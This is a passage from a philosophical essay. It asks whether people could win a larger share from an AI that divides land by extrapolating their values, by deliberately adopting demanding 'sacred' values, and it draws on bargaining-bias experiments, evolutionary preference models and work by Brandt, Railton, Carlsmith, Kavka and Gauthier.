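A large reward for expressing an attitude may even make a person less likely to adopt it. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a tedious task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell someone else it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who hadn't praised it. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

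The usual explanation is that a student paid $20 knows he lied for the money, while a student paid $1 lacks that excuse and eases his discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad. Ana's 35 hectares are more like the $20. As long as she remembers the land deal, it explains her visits to the shrines, and she has no need to conclude that she must love the place. She might come to value the place for its own sake sooner if she were only half aware of her motive, or if the advantage were too small to account for the trouble she takes.

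The experiment was small, with 40 students in each comparison, and relied on the students' own reports of how they felt. Later experiments with financial advisers had different results. In a 2017 study by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche, included in a survey of this literature by Schwardmann and colleagues, some participants earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. When these participants later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that asset than participants who had earned no commission. Professional advisers have also put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they were paid to sell, which they would be unlikely to do if they knew they were deceiving their clients.

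So people sometimes believe their own pitch even when they are obviously paid to make it. But the advisers had changed their opinion of an investment, and they presumably still wanted to make money. Their case is closer to Fred's mistake about the box than to acquiring a new terminal value.

### Bargainers who know their side too early

People may also change their idea of what they deserve during a negotiation. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had students bargain over wages, with a costly strike if they failed to agree. Each side's idea of a fair wage favored that side, and participants remembered more of the facts that helped them. This doesn't settle whether the demand or the belief that it was fair came first, since a negotiator might announce a high figure for effect and then work out a justification.

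In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to settle, and they paid legal fees for every five minutes they went without settling. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same pages. The participants didn't know the amount of the award while they were bargaining.

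Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and named a settlement that would seem fair to a neutral outsider. A correct guess earned a bonus. Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and the other half learned them afterwards, just before the talks. Both groups had an incentive to win, so if people slanted their estimates purely as a tactic, the timing shouldn't have mattered much.

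Pairs who learned their roles before reading the case disagreed more about the judge and about fairness, and they more often failed to settle. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise an honest estimate already made. When they controlled for the differences in perception, the timing of the roles no longer seemed to affect whether a pair settled.

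Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning their roles early again made participants less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. In the original, early knowledge widened the gap between paired participants by about one standard deviation, both in their judgments of fairness and in their estimates of the judge's award. In the replication, it widened these gaps by 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the result pointed the same way and biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for it. I read it more cautiously, as support for a modest bias whose effect on actual deals remains uncertain.

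Related findings have replicated less well. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a 2015 study of self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and a somewhat different design. Beliefs leaned, if anything, in the opposite direction from the original result.

The bias can also shrink quickly. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. A conviction that someone gives up after listing a few weaknesses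 in their case is probably a mistaken estimate. If Ana's demand rested only on such an estimate, she would be much easier to persuade than Cara.

Some effects of a role outlast it. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because, as Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner point out, the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to distort their view. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) also describes an unpublished experiment in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. The instructions told them to be fair and objective, but their role still affected both what they believed and what they wished for. A wish is closer to a value than a belief is, though wanting one's own side to win a case is still far from holding something sacred.

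Real negotiations are harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a similar bias about fairness. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own. As Autor notes, the answers might have been strategic. If so, the survey results would include some bluffs as well as sincere beliefs.

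### Iran's nuclear program

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for money or other material goods. Most research on sacred values concerns religious or territorial disputes in which the value is far older than the people who hold it. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) chose to study Iran's nuclear program because it was recent.

Researchers asked a small group of Iranians about giving up their country's nuclear program. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports 75 participants and four possible answers, ranging from disarmament definitely needing to happen to ruling it out however great the benefits. Begley, in *When nukes become sacred*, reports 72 participants and adds that they were college graduates with an average age of 28. Some of them treated the program as sacred, and they disapproved more strongly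 of a deal to end it when the deal included money, whereas someone who merely wanted a good price would have liked that deal better.

The same researchers returned to the subject in 2010, in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. According to a review in E-International Relations, Iranians who held the program sacred were more opposed to giving it up in exchange for substantial aid or sanctions relief than to giving it up without either.

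Iran's leaders had spent years saying publicly that they could not compromise on the program. Perhaps the government took this firm line for advantage and some citizens came to hold it sincerely, as with Schelling's union officials and their members. The studies are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it, because the experimenters varied the deal they offered, not the government's rhetoric, and didn't question the same people before the program became a national cause. Participants may already have cared deeply about sovereignty and seen the program as a new instance of that older value.

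If the story is true, the strategist and the believer are different people. Likewise, a draw decided which side the debaters took, and an experimenter assigned the bargainers their roles. Nobody in these studies deliberately adopted a value to gain leverage. To test Ana's case directly, researchers would have to reward people for actually holding a demanding value and give them months to acquire it however they liked. They would then remove the reward and check, perhaps a year later, who still held the value and whether it depended on a belief that had changed along the way.

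### Demanding values without a schemer

Over generations, bargaining can also make demanding values more common without changing anyone's mind. In economists' models of this process, people act on their preferences, but their actual gains determine how many people share those preferences in the next generation. The gains might be land, and the preferences might pass from parents to children or spread because people imitate the successful.

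Suppose that in each generation people pair off at random to divide a valley of 100 hectares by Nash's rule, and that everyone's values are in plain view. At first, everyone just wants land and gets 50 hectares. Then a few holdouts appear, with Ana's threshold of 70. A holdout who meets an ordinary person gets 85 hectares and leaves 15, so holdouts multiply. As they become common, they meet each other more often, and two holdouts get nothing. The two types do equally well when 70% of the population are holdouts:

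ordinary person: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 15 = 25.5 hectares

holdout: 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 0 = 25.5 hectares

Everyone now gets about half as much land as they did before the first holdout appeared. No one planned this, and no holdout needs to know that her value ever gave anyone an advantage.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a much more general result in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from her true payoff, some amount of the distortion benefits her. The benefit comes entirely from how her opponents react, as it does when Ben gives way to a holdout. Selection that favors higher payoffs therefore won't leave a population that simply maximizes its payoffs.

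In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more hopeful conclusion about where such a process can settle. They allowed every possible preference to appear and found that, when people can see one another's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning the population couldn't do better on average by behaving differently. The mixture of holdouts and ordinary people is inefficient because 49% of its meetings end with nobody getting any land. Newcomers could invade it by treating everyone else as the existing population did but splitting the valley evenly with one another.

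Demanding values can still persist. Suppose almost everyone has a threshold of 49. Two such people split the valley evenly and get 50 hectares each. A newcomer who just wants land would get only 25.5 hectares when bargaining with one of them, and a holdout with a threshold of 70 would get nothing, so neither type can spread. Members of this population get the same 50 hectares each as people who just want land, but they would rather have nothing than 40 hectares, and they might describe this preference as a sense of fairness.

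The result changes when nobody can see anyone else's values. Ben can't make a special concession to a holdout if he doesn't know that she is one. If the custom is to offer half, she refuses her 50 hectares and gets nothing, and her type dies out. Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium in true payoffs, meaning that no one could get more by acting differently while the others acted as before. A threshold of 49 could survive, but only because it never leads anyone to refuse an offer of half.

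People can see one another's values, but only imperfectly. Heifetz and colleagues found that distorted preferences can persist under those conditions too, and Dekel and colleagues found that even a slight chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can destabilize some inefficient outcomes. An AI that read everyone's values would make those values fully visible, but only for a single bargain, with no later generations in which the winning values could spread.

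The models show what selection could do under their assumptions, but not that it produced any particular human value. They still complicate the comparison between Ana and Cara. Although Cara has never thought about bargaining, her family may hold the valley sacred because, over many generations, the families that did so gained more land.

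## What fuller knowledge and longer reflection would remove

Before the AI bargains on Ana's behalf, it has to extrapolate her values, and a short argument suggests that her new value wouldn't survive. She adopted it because she believed it would give her a bargaining advantage. Extrapolation corrects people's beliefs and shows them their own motives, so Ana would see why she holds the value and give it up.

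This is right about a commitment that is still only a means to more land and that rests on a mistake. Suppose Ana thinks both sides get nothing if talks fail, when in fact a coin toss would decide who gets the whole valley. A threshold of 70 hectares would then bring her no extra land, and she would have no reason to keep it if she knew about the coin toss. But her belief may be true. In the original example the threshold raises her share from 50 hectares to 85, and learning more won't change that. Fuller knowledge could even spread the strategy, because people who just want land and have never heard of Nash would learn that reverence would gain them 35 hectares.

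The argument also fails once the value no longer depends on the motive for adopting it. The settled convert no longer reveres the valley for the sake of the land deal, so she can keep revering the valley whatever she learns about the deal. People also don't always reject a motive when they recognize it. The convert has known her motive from the start and is pleased with it.

Ana's reverence may depend on other beliefs, though. If she holds the valley sacred because she believes her ancestors are buried there, but the graves belong to another family, correcting her belief with the AI's information may remove her reverence. She may have deliberately avoided finding out. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if it is, but would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls Fred's volition on this point muddled,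 and muddled opposition counts for less in CEV. Ana would be muddled in the same way if she forbade anyone to open the graves but would be heartbroken to learn who was in them. Cara would be too, if her reverence rested on the same belief.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Philosophers developed tests of this kind before CEV, mostly as accounts of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) summarizes the common idea as the view that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go.

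In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the time when they matter. It needs no therapist and works only through facts and logic. The repetition is needed because a person can know a fact without it affecting what she wants. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may know that the neighbor's spaniel is harmless and still want to cross the road to avoid it. If she pictures the harmless spaniel often enough, the wish may fade.

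Brandt meant people to use the test. He believed its results would settle practical questions about what to want and choose, as Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

Brandt's procedure might change Ana's values in a way that correcting her beliefs would not. Suppose she feels reverence at the shrines mainly because people there have always applauded her. Brandt would have her repeatedly picture the shrines with nobody watching and no land at stake. Her reverence should weaken if it was only an association with applause, and stay if she has come to love the place. Nobody can tell in advance which would happen, because it depends on how her desires actually respond. The students in the motorcycle case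 did something similar when they listed the weaknesses in their own side, and their bias shrank within minutes, but they were revising an estimate of a judge's award rather than a desire.

Peter Railton, another philosopher, proposed a different test in 1986. He imagined a version of the person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors of reasoning, and asked what that version "would want himself to want" in the actual person's situation. The test uses what the informed version wants for the actual person because the informed version's own desires may have no bearing on that person's good. For example, someone who knew everything might long to work on a mathematical problem that the actual person couldn't understand.

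Railton's adviser could be a poor safeguard against strategic values. Before her conversion, Ana just wants land. Her adviser wants land too, knows exactly how the AI will divide the valley, and sees that she would get 35 more hectares if she revered the valley, so he would want her to revere it. Once she is a settled convert, her adviser probably reveres the valley himself and wants her to go on doing so. Railton was explaining what is good for a person, and reverence may well be good for Ana, but Ben has no reason to accept that as a ground for giving her more land.

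### Desires that survive every fact

A desire can also pass Brandt's test just because it is hard to change. A man who has counted stairs since childhood may go on wanting to count them however vividly he pictures the facts about stairs. His desire would then be rational in Brandt's sense, although nothing about the stairs gives him a reason to count them.

The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two interpretations of what a desire's survival shows. On the "democratic" interpretation, which the chapter attributes to Brandt and criticizes, a desire counts as rational because it survives, for whatever reason. On the "elite" interpretation, a desire survives because the person recognizes that it is rational, and the facts help her see which of her desires come from faulty reasoning or peculiar associations.

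The democratic interpretation gives Ana a reason to make her conversion as deep as she can, because her reverence will survive reflection if she starts early and keeps every festival. The elite interpretation might exclude her reverence, since associating a valley with a favorable land division is peculiar. But it needs some standard of rational desire other than surviving reflection. Cara may revere the valley because her grandmother sang to her there, and it is hard to find a standard that rules out Ana's associations without also ruling out Cara's.

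### The order of experiences and the choice of judge

Brandt and Railton both assume that full information would lead a person to one result. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. To compare the lives open to someone, an adviser has to know what living each one is like. She could live them one after another and remember them all, but her memories would keep her from experiencing some of them properly. If she remembers haggling over land in one life, she can't grow up in the valley as Cara did, without a thought of bargaining. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then have judged the lives at different times and from different points of view. Those judgments may conflict, and more information doesn't settle which should prevail.

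The order in which Ana learns things could matter in the same way. Suppose her extrapolation includes reading the record of the land deal and spending a quiet year among the shrines. If she reads the record first, she may distrust everything she feels that year. But if she reads it after the year is over, she may see it as the odd story of how she found a place she loves. She has the same information in both cases. Ten such experiences could be arranged in 3,628,800 orders.

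An AI could run Ana's reflection many times in different orders and see how often the value survives. Suppose it chose one run at random to represent her, and the value survived in a fraction *p* of them. Her expected share would be

50 + 35*p* hectares.

If only one run in ten preserved the value, she could still expect 53.5 hectares, so she would gain by adopting it unless the drawbacks outweighed the extra 3.5 hectares for her. Some writers on CEV suggest giving the different versions of a person seats in a parliament, where they vote and trade. That could recreate the original problem among the versions of Ana, because those who would rather have no deal than a small share may again bargain best.

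In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) starts from choices such as that between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. She asks how we are to compare such lives when each would make us a different person, with different loves and hates. Ana's choice is much like the one between a religious and a secular life. A judge who reveres the valley will think the unconverted Ana is missing something, while a judge who doesn't will think the converted Ana has fooled herself.

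Rosati also denies that a fully informed self has authority over the actual person. According to *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997), Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that these ideals can count among the person's motives. That would help with the convert, who hopes to lose her reverence, but not with the settled convert, whose ideals agree with it.

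Other defenders reply to Sobel that an adviser's ranking can be rough but still useful, like ordinary people's judgments about their own lives. That is a fair reply for someone choosing a career, but it is less reassuring in the valley, where 35 hectares depend on a single judgment about whether Ana's value stays.

### Learning where a value came from

Ana might still lose her value under idealization if she learned how she got it. In his later account, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants green shoes outlawed and is convinced he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of all the emotions at work in him, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

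Fred's hatred of Steve is hidden from Fred in the same way. In the full version of Yudkowsky's 2004 example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, and only a look inside his mind shows that this is a rationalization.

In both cases, the AI uncovers a motive that the man is still acting on, didn't know about, and disapproves of. The settled convert, by contrast, already knows about the land deal, no longer depends on it for her reverence, and may see nothing wrong with it. Similarly, reminding Allport's sailor about his wages wouldn't stop him missing the sea.

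The case would be different if Ana had forgotten the deal and believed she first came to the valley out of curiosity. Learning the truth might embarrass her, especially among people who had been sincere all along. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar case. Betty is passionate about a cause, but her passion comes from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Carlsmith stipulates that Betty would reject her passion if she knew this, but somebody else might be grateful to Beatrice for introducing her to a good cause.

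The effect of learning a value's origin depends partly on the person's attitude toward that origin. L. W. Sumner, who writes on well-being, counts a person's values as authentic as long as learning their origins would not undermine them. By this standard, two women could adopt the same value for the same advantage, and only the one who felt guilty about doing so would lose it.

Perhaps Ana ought to be troubled even if she isn't. If a hypnotist would have convinced her that the valley has twelve graves regardless of the actual number, she should count them again, because her belief is no evidence of how many there are. If she thinks of the valley's sacredness as a fact she could get wrong, the land deal should worry her in the same way, because she would have come to believe the valley was sacred whether or not it was.

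But her reverence may be a way of caring about the valley rather than a belief about a further fact. David Enoch, a critic of idealization, points out that people check a watch's batteries because they want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason to check. Similarly, if Ana's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, an unreliable origin can't have led her away from some independent truth about it.

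Another possible objection is that the same process would have taught Ana to revere anything the bargaining rule rewarded her for revering, such as a swamp. Carlsmith considers this test for telling persuasion from manipulation, and finds it plausible that a speaker who could convince you of anything is a dubious influence. He also points out that people become attached to their hometowns and families in much the same way. Cara would have revered a different valley if she had grown up there.

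### Carlsmith on choosing an idealization

Carlsmith thinks the problem is more fundamental than any one test, because human minds don't keep values separate from beliefs, habits and feelings. If they did, an AI could improve a person's knowledge without changing her values. But part of the purpose of idealization is to work out which of these things amount to her values, so its designers can't simply specify that it must not change her values.

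He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his extrapolated self reads it, he will think he has seen the truth, and if he doesn't, he will still think of it as brainwashing. The valley's festivals present the same problem. Ten years of festivals might count as deeper acquaintance with the valley, and they might also give the bluffer a sincere reverence she never had.

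Designers could try to choose the procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, and the most natural choice seems to be one that gives people full information. Carlsmith replies that knowing all the facts still wouldn't determine what people should want for its own sake. A being who knew everything might also be so alien that its wishes would be no guide to ours.

They could instead use the procedure that each person actually prefers. But people can be torn about this too, and some would choose to stop inquiring early and keep their illusions. Carlsmith asks whether we should force the full picture on them anyway. Ana would also have another chance to be strategic, since she could come to prefer a kind of reflection that includes many festivals and leaves out the records of the land deal.

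Choosing the procedure she would prefer after being idealized is circular, because somebody must first decide how to idealize her. Carlsmith adds that such self-approval is easy to produce. A person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may well believe afterward that the brainwashing showed her the truth.

He still sees some use in reflection. Many different procedures might agree, and he expects nearly all of them to reject a life devoted to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he would treat idealized selves as advisers whom a person may follow or not, which leaves part of the answer up to that person. This creates a problem for an AI dividing the valley. Reverence for ancestral land is much more ordinary than a passion for eating bricks, so reasonable procedures could easily disagree about it. If Ana could choose the procedure, she could choose her share of the land.

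### Growing up farther together

Ana might change more from being with other people than from learning more. Yudkowsky included the clause "had grown up farther together" partly to bring in the social forces that make people nicer. He thought moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and gave the end of racial segregation on buses as a recent example. He wanted the AI to anticipate what would horrify later generations.

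Ana adopted her threshold to bargain against Ben. If the AI modeled the two of them as neighbors for thirty years, she might come to understand what living on 15 hectares was like for him and no longer mind sharing. A slight change in her attitude wouldn't help him much. If her threshold fell from 70 hectares to 50, she would still get 75 under Nash's rule.

Contact could also make Ana more stubborn. The debaters who listened to the other side for an hour came away with much the same bias. If Ana spent her thirty years defending the shrines against Ben, she might care about them more, and Ben might develop a threshold of his own, which could leave them both with nothing. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they meet as equals and cooperate toward common goals, with the support of the authorities. People competing for the same valley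 are poorly placed to meet these conditions.

An AI could model Ana and Ben under better conditions, perhaps working together on an irrigation scheme. Yudkowsky allows for some selection of this kind, since he thinks CEV might not extrapolate certain social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. But a designer who includes the irrigation scheme and leaves out the quarrels has already decided what kind of person Ana should become. Yudkowsky described extrapolation as looking for "the light in human nature", but added that he wasn't sure about this part.

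The clause also does not single out strategic values. If thirty years with Ben would soften Ana's reverence, they might soften Cara's too. Cara may even have more to discover if everyone she knew as a child shared her view.

### The five cases with the facts in hand

With fuller knowledge, the bluffer and the resolver would both still want only land, so each would be left with 50 hectares, unless an ideal reasoner in the resolver's place would have some further reason to keep her word.

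The convert's result is harder to predict. She already knows her motive, so being reminded of it won't change her. Brandt's repetition might change her if her conversion is recent and depends on applause or on the thought of the land. If her reverence survives, she gets 85 hectares and still hopes to lose the reverence. That hope is a better reason for removing the value than any fact she could still learn, but it concerns the kind of person she wishes to be.

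The settled convert would probably keep both her reverence and her 85 hectares. Like Cara, she could lose them if she was wrong about the graves, if the AI happened to choose an order of experiences that made her suspicious of herself, or if years with Ben changed her mind.

Cara also faces a risk that the settled convert doesn't. Her family may hold the valley sacred because families that did so gained more land, but nobody has told her this. She thinks her grandmother taught her to honor the graves for the sake of the dead. Learning the family history could shock her in the same way as the printout of the green-shoes campaigner's emotions. If it destroyed her reverence, she would get 50 hectares, while the settled convert, who has always known about her own land deal, would still get 85.

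## Whether an ideal reasoner would keep a commitment that pays

Extrapolation is supposed to improve a person's reasoning as well as her knowledge, and good reasoning includes good strategy. An extrapolated Ana could work out how Ben would respond to any refusal. In his later account of CEV, Yudkowsky also gives extrapolated people better self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves, which the person in the toxin puzzle lacked. So idealized people might be better able to keep an advantageous commitment or adopt a new one.

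Whether Ana has to change her values to get a better share depends on what the extrapolated selves can do. Under Nash's rule, she would have to, because the AI computes the division from their values. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates negotiate, and a delegate known to vote down bad offers gets better ones. Ana's delegate could therefore gain by adopting a policy of refusing bad offers, even if Ana still only wants land.

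### Chicken in the valley

Suppose Ana and Ben both just want land, and each extrapolated self can choose whether to acquire a threshold of 70 hectares before the AI applies Nash's rule. Measured by the values they started with, they get these shares, with Ana's first:

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben adopts the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays as she is | 50, 50 | 15, 85 |
| Ana adopts the threshold | 85, 15 | 0, 0 |

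Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If the players don't randomize, the game has two stable outcomes, and in each exactly one player adopts the threshold. If Ana has adopted it, Ben won't, because he would get nothing instead of 15 hectares. Ana won't give hers up, because she would drop from 85 hectares to 50. But they start in identical positions, so they have no obvious way of settling who gets the 85.

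Ana and Ben might each decide at random whether to adopt the threshold. If Ben adopts it with probability *q*, Ana can expect 85(1 − *q*) hectares from adopting it and 50(1 − *q*) + 15*q* from not adopting it. These are equal when *q* is 0.7. The same holds for Ben, so if each adopts the threshold with probability 0.7, neither can do better by changing. Both then adopt it 49% of the time, in which case both get nothing, and each can expect 25.5 hectares overall. Ana and Ben reach by calculation the same figures that selection produced over many generations.

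Ideal reasoners might find a way out. They could toss a coin for the right to adopt the threshold, which would bring each of them 50 hectares on average and rule out a breakdown, though it would give them no more on average than leaving their values alone. They might also realize that they think alike. If Ana is sure that Ben's extrapolated self will reach whatever conclusion hers does, she can't hope to adopt the threshold with a higher probability than he does. With the same probability *q* for both, each can expect

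50(1 − *q*)² + (85 + 15)*q*(1 − *q*) = 50(1 − *q*²) hectares,

which is greatest when *q* is zero. This is a good argument against adopting the threshold, but only between reasoners who really are alike and know it. Extrapolations of different people start from different minds, and Cara has her threshold before anyone starts reasoning.

Each player also has more than two options. If Ana's threshold is *a* and Ben's is *b*, and *a* + *b* is less than 100, Nash's rule gives Ana (100 + *a* − *b*)/2 hectares. Each gains by raising their own threshold until the sum gets close to 100, and beyond 100 there is no deal. An ideal Ben might protect himself with a threshold of 49, like the one that could persist under selection, because Ana could then get no more than 51 hectares. This protects him only if Ana knows his threshold and can still adjust her own.

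### Kavka's deterrence paradox

During the Cold War, philosophers discussed the same problem with nuclear missiles instead of land. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. The intention would very likely deter the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that could justify it.

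Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People usually condemn an intention to do wrong because it leads to the wrong act, but the intention to retaliate also affects the rival, and if it deters the rival, the leader never has to carry it out. Kavka also concludes that a leader who is both rational and good can't form this intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful leader could form the intention.

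The third conclusion is that the good leader should try to corrupt himself. He has to start a process that he hopes will change his values, such as a re-education program, because he can't change them by making himself a promise. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a good college hoping that his classmates' habits will rub off on him. The leader could also hand the decision to an automatic machine or to somebody known to be vengeful. Kavka treats the leader's altered future self as a third kind of agent who could be given the decision.

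Ana's years of festivals are a re-education program of this kind. Unlike retaliation, refusing 60 hectares kills nobody, but at first she doesn't want to refuse, just as the leader doesn't want to retaliate.

Kavka adds a variation close to extrapolation, in which a leader is already somewhat corrupt and already intends to retaliate. It can be wrong for this leader to reform, because he would lose the intention that prevents the attack. Ana, the convert, is in a similar position when the AI offers to turn her into the person she would like to be. She hopes to lose her reverence someday, but she also wants the extra land, so she has a reason to wait until the AI has divided the valley. Her reason is prudential, since she would only gain 35 hectares at Ben's expense, while the leader's is moral, since he has millions of lives to protect. But extrapolation depends on what she would want, even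 if her reason isn't moral, and she would want the land.

### Whether it is rational to carry it out

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats no longer affect what he does. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, Ana could have good reason to make herself refuse 60 hectares, but refusing them would still be a mistake. An idealization that corrected her reasoning would therefore remove the commitment.

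David Gauthier rejects this view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's a week later. The first farmer wants help, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by helping in return. If he considers only the consequences of each act as it comes, he can't sincerely promise to help, and because his neighbor knows this, they harvest alone. An objector, who Gauthier thinks might be Parfit, advises the farmer to convince himself of a false view of rationality so that he can make the promise.

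Gauthier replies that if a way of reasoning makes people do worse by their own aims, we should look for another account of good reasoning. He would judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, including the promises it lets a person make. If the farmer gains by promising help and then giving it, giving it is rational too. Gauthier would also drink Kavka's toxin. He points out that most people would agree to be strapped to a couch overnight with a tube of toxin in their mouths if that was the only way to earn the million dollars, and that simply deciding to drink it is more comfortable.

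In 1984 Gauthier had defended nuclear retaliation on similar grounds. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier argued that the deterrent intention is rational because forming it serves the agent best, and that acting on it is rational because the intention is. This argument would support the resolver. The philosopher David Lewis admired Gauthier's article, but he sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984).

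By 1994 Gauthier had a stricter condition, that a person should honor a commitment only if she expects that making and honoring it will leave her better off than if she had never made it. The farmer meets this condition, because trading help is better than harvesting alone. Ana's resolution, taken on its own, fails it, because refusing 60 hectares leaves her with nothing, and she would have had 50 without the resolution. So she shouldn't follow through, and if she knows in advance that she would have to carry out the resolution, she can't rationally make it.

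MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes a solution that keeps the usual theory of rationality, in which the rational act is the one that best serves a person's present preferences. MacIntosh applies this theory to the choice of preferences too. The leader most wants to minimize harm, and he can best do that by coming to prefer, for its own sake, to retaliate if attacked. If the attack comes, he retaliates because he now wants to, so he is rational both in adopting the preference and in acting on it. In an example with invented numbers, the new preference has a 99% chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1% chance of ending in 100 harms, for an expected benefit of about 98, while merely being free not to retaliate is worth 50.

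MacIntosh argues that the leader has no reason to give up the preference for retaliation, or to regret acquiring it, even after deterrence has failed and the preference no longer serves a purpose. The leader would have a reason to give it up if he wanted retaliation only as a means. But although he acquired the preference as a means, he now wants retaliation for its own sake. Ana's converts have a value with the same history. MacIntosh thinks something similar happens in ordinary life, for example when a teenager who wants to be accepted learns that his friends will accept him only if he stops needing their approval.

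Kavka had considered this solution and called it another form of corruption. MacIntosh asks by what standard the leader is corrupt. He no longer has his old preferences, and while he had them, they gave him reason to replace them. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that Ben should be worse off because of Ana's change. Ben can complain of unfairness without accusing her of reasoning badly.

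MacIntosh also wants people to change their preferences as little as possible. The leader should go on hating harm in every other situation and not retaliate against an attacker whom no threat could have stopped. By that rule, Ana has no reason to hold the valley sacred. She needs only to prefer no deal to a small share in bargains where this preference could improve the offer. If she learned that the AI ignored thresholds, she would happily take 60 hectares. So an expert strategist with full control of her preferences would differ from Cara, who would still refuse. The settled convert resembles Cara because festivals change people less precisely, and the convert came to care about the graves as well as the hectares.

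MacIntosh thinks that an ideally rational person's preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage of changing them, much as her beliefs change when she sees evidence. People who can't do this have an excuse, but they fall short of the ideal. But Persson and Hieronymi would expect seeing the advantage to give her only a desire to have the new preference. This disagreement matters to Ana in ordinary life, since she may need years of festivals to change her preferences. It matters less to her extrapolated self, who could edit her own preferences if seeing the advantage didn't change them.

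However, MacIntosh allows that someone who cares most about keeping her present character has no reason to change it for advantage. If Ana would rather remain a person who deals fairly with Ben than gain 35 hectares, she can understand the strategy perfectly and still turn it down. In that case her concern for fairness stops her, and better reasoning alone wouldn't give her that concern.

### Updateless reasoning

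A resolver might also defend her refusal with updateless reasoning, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless reasoner follows the policy she judges would have been best to adopt before she learned what situation she would be in.

A standard example involves a very reliable predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. An updateless reasoner pays, even if she had never heard of the game before and had promised nothing.

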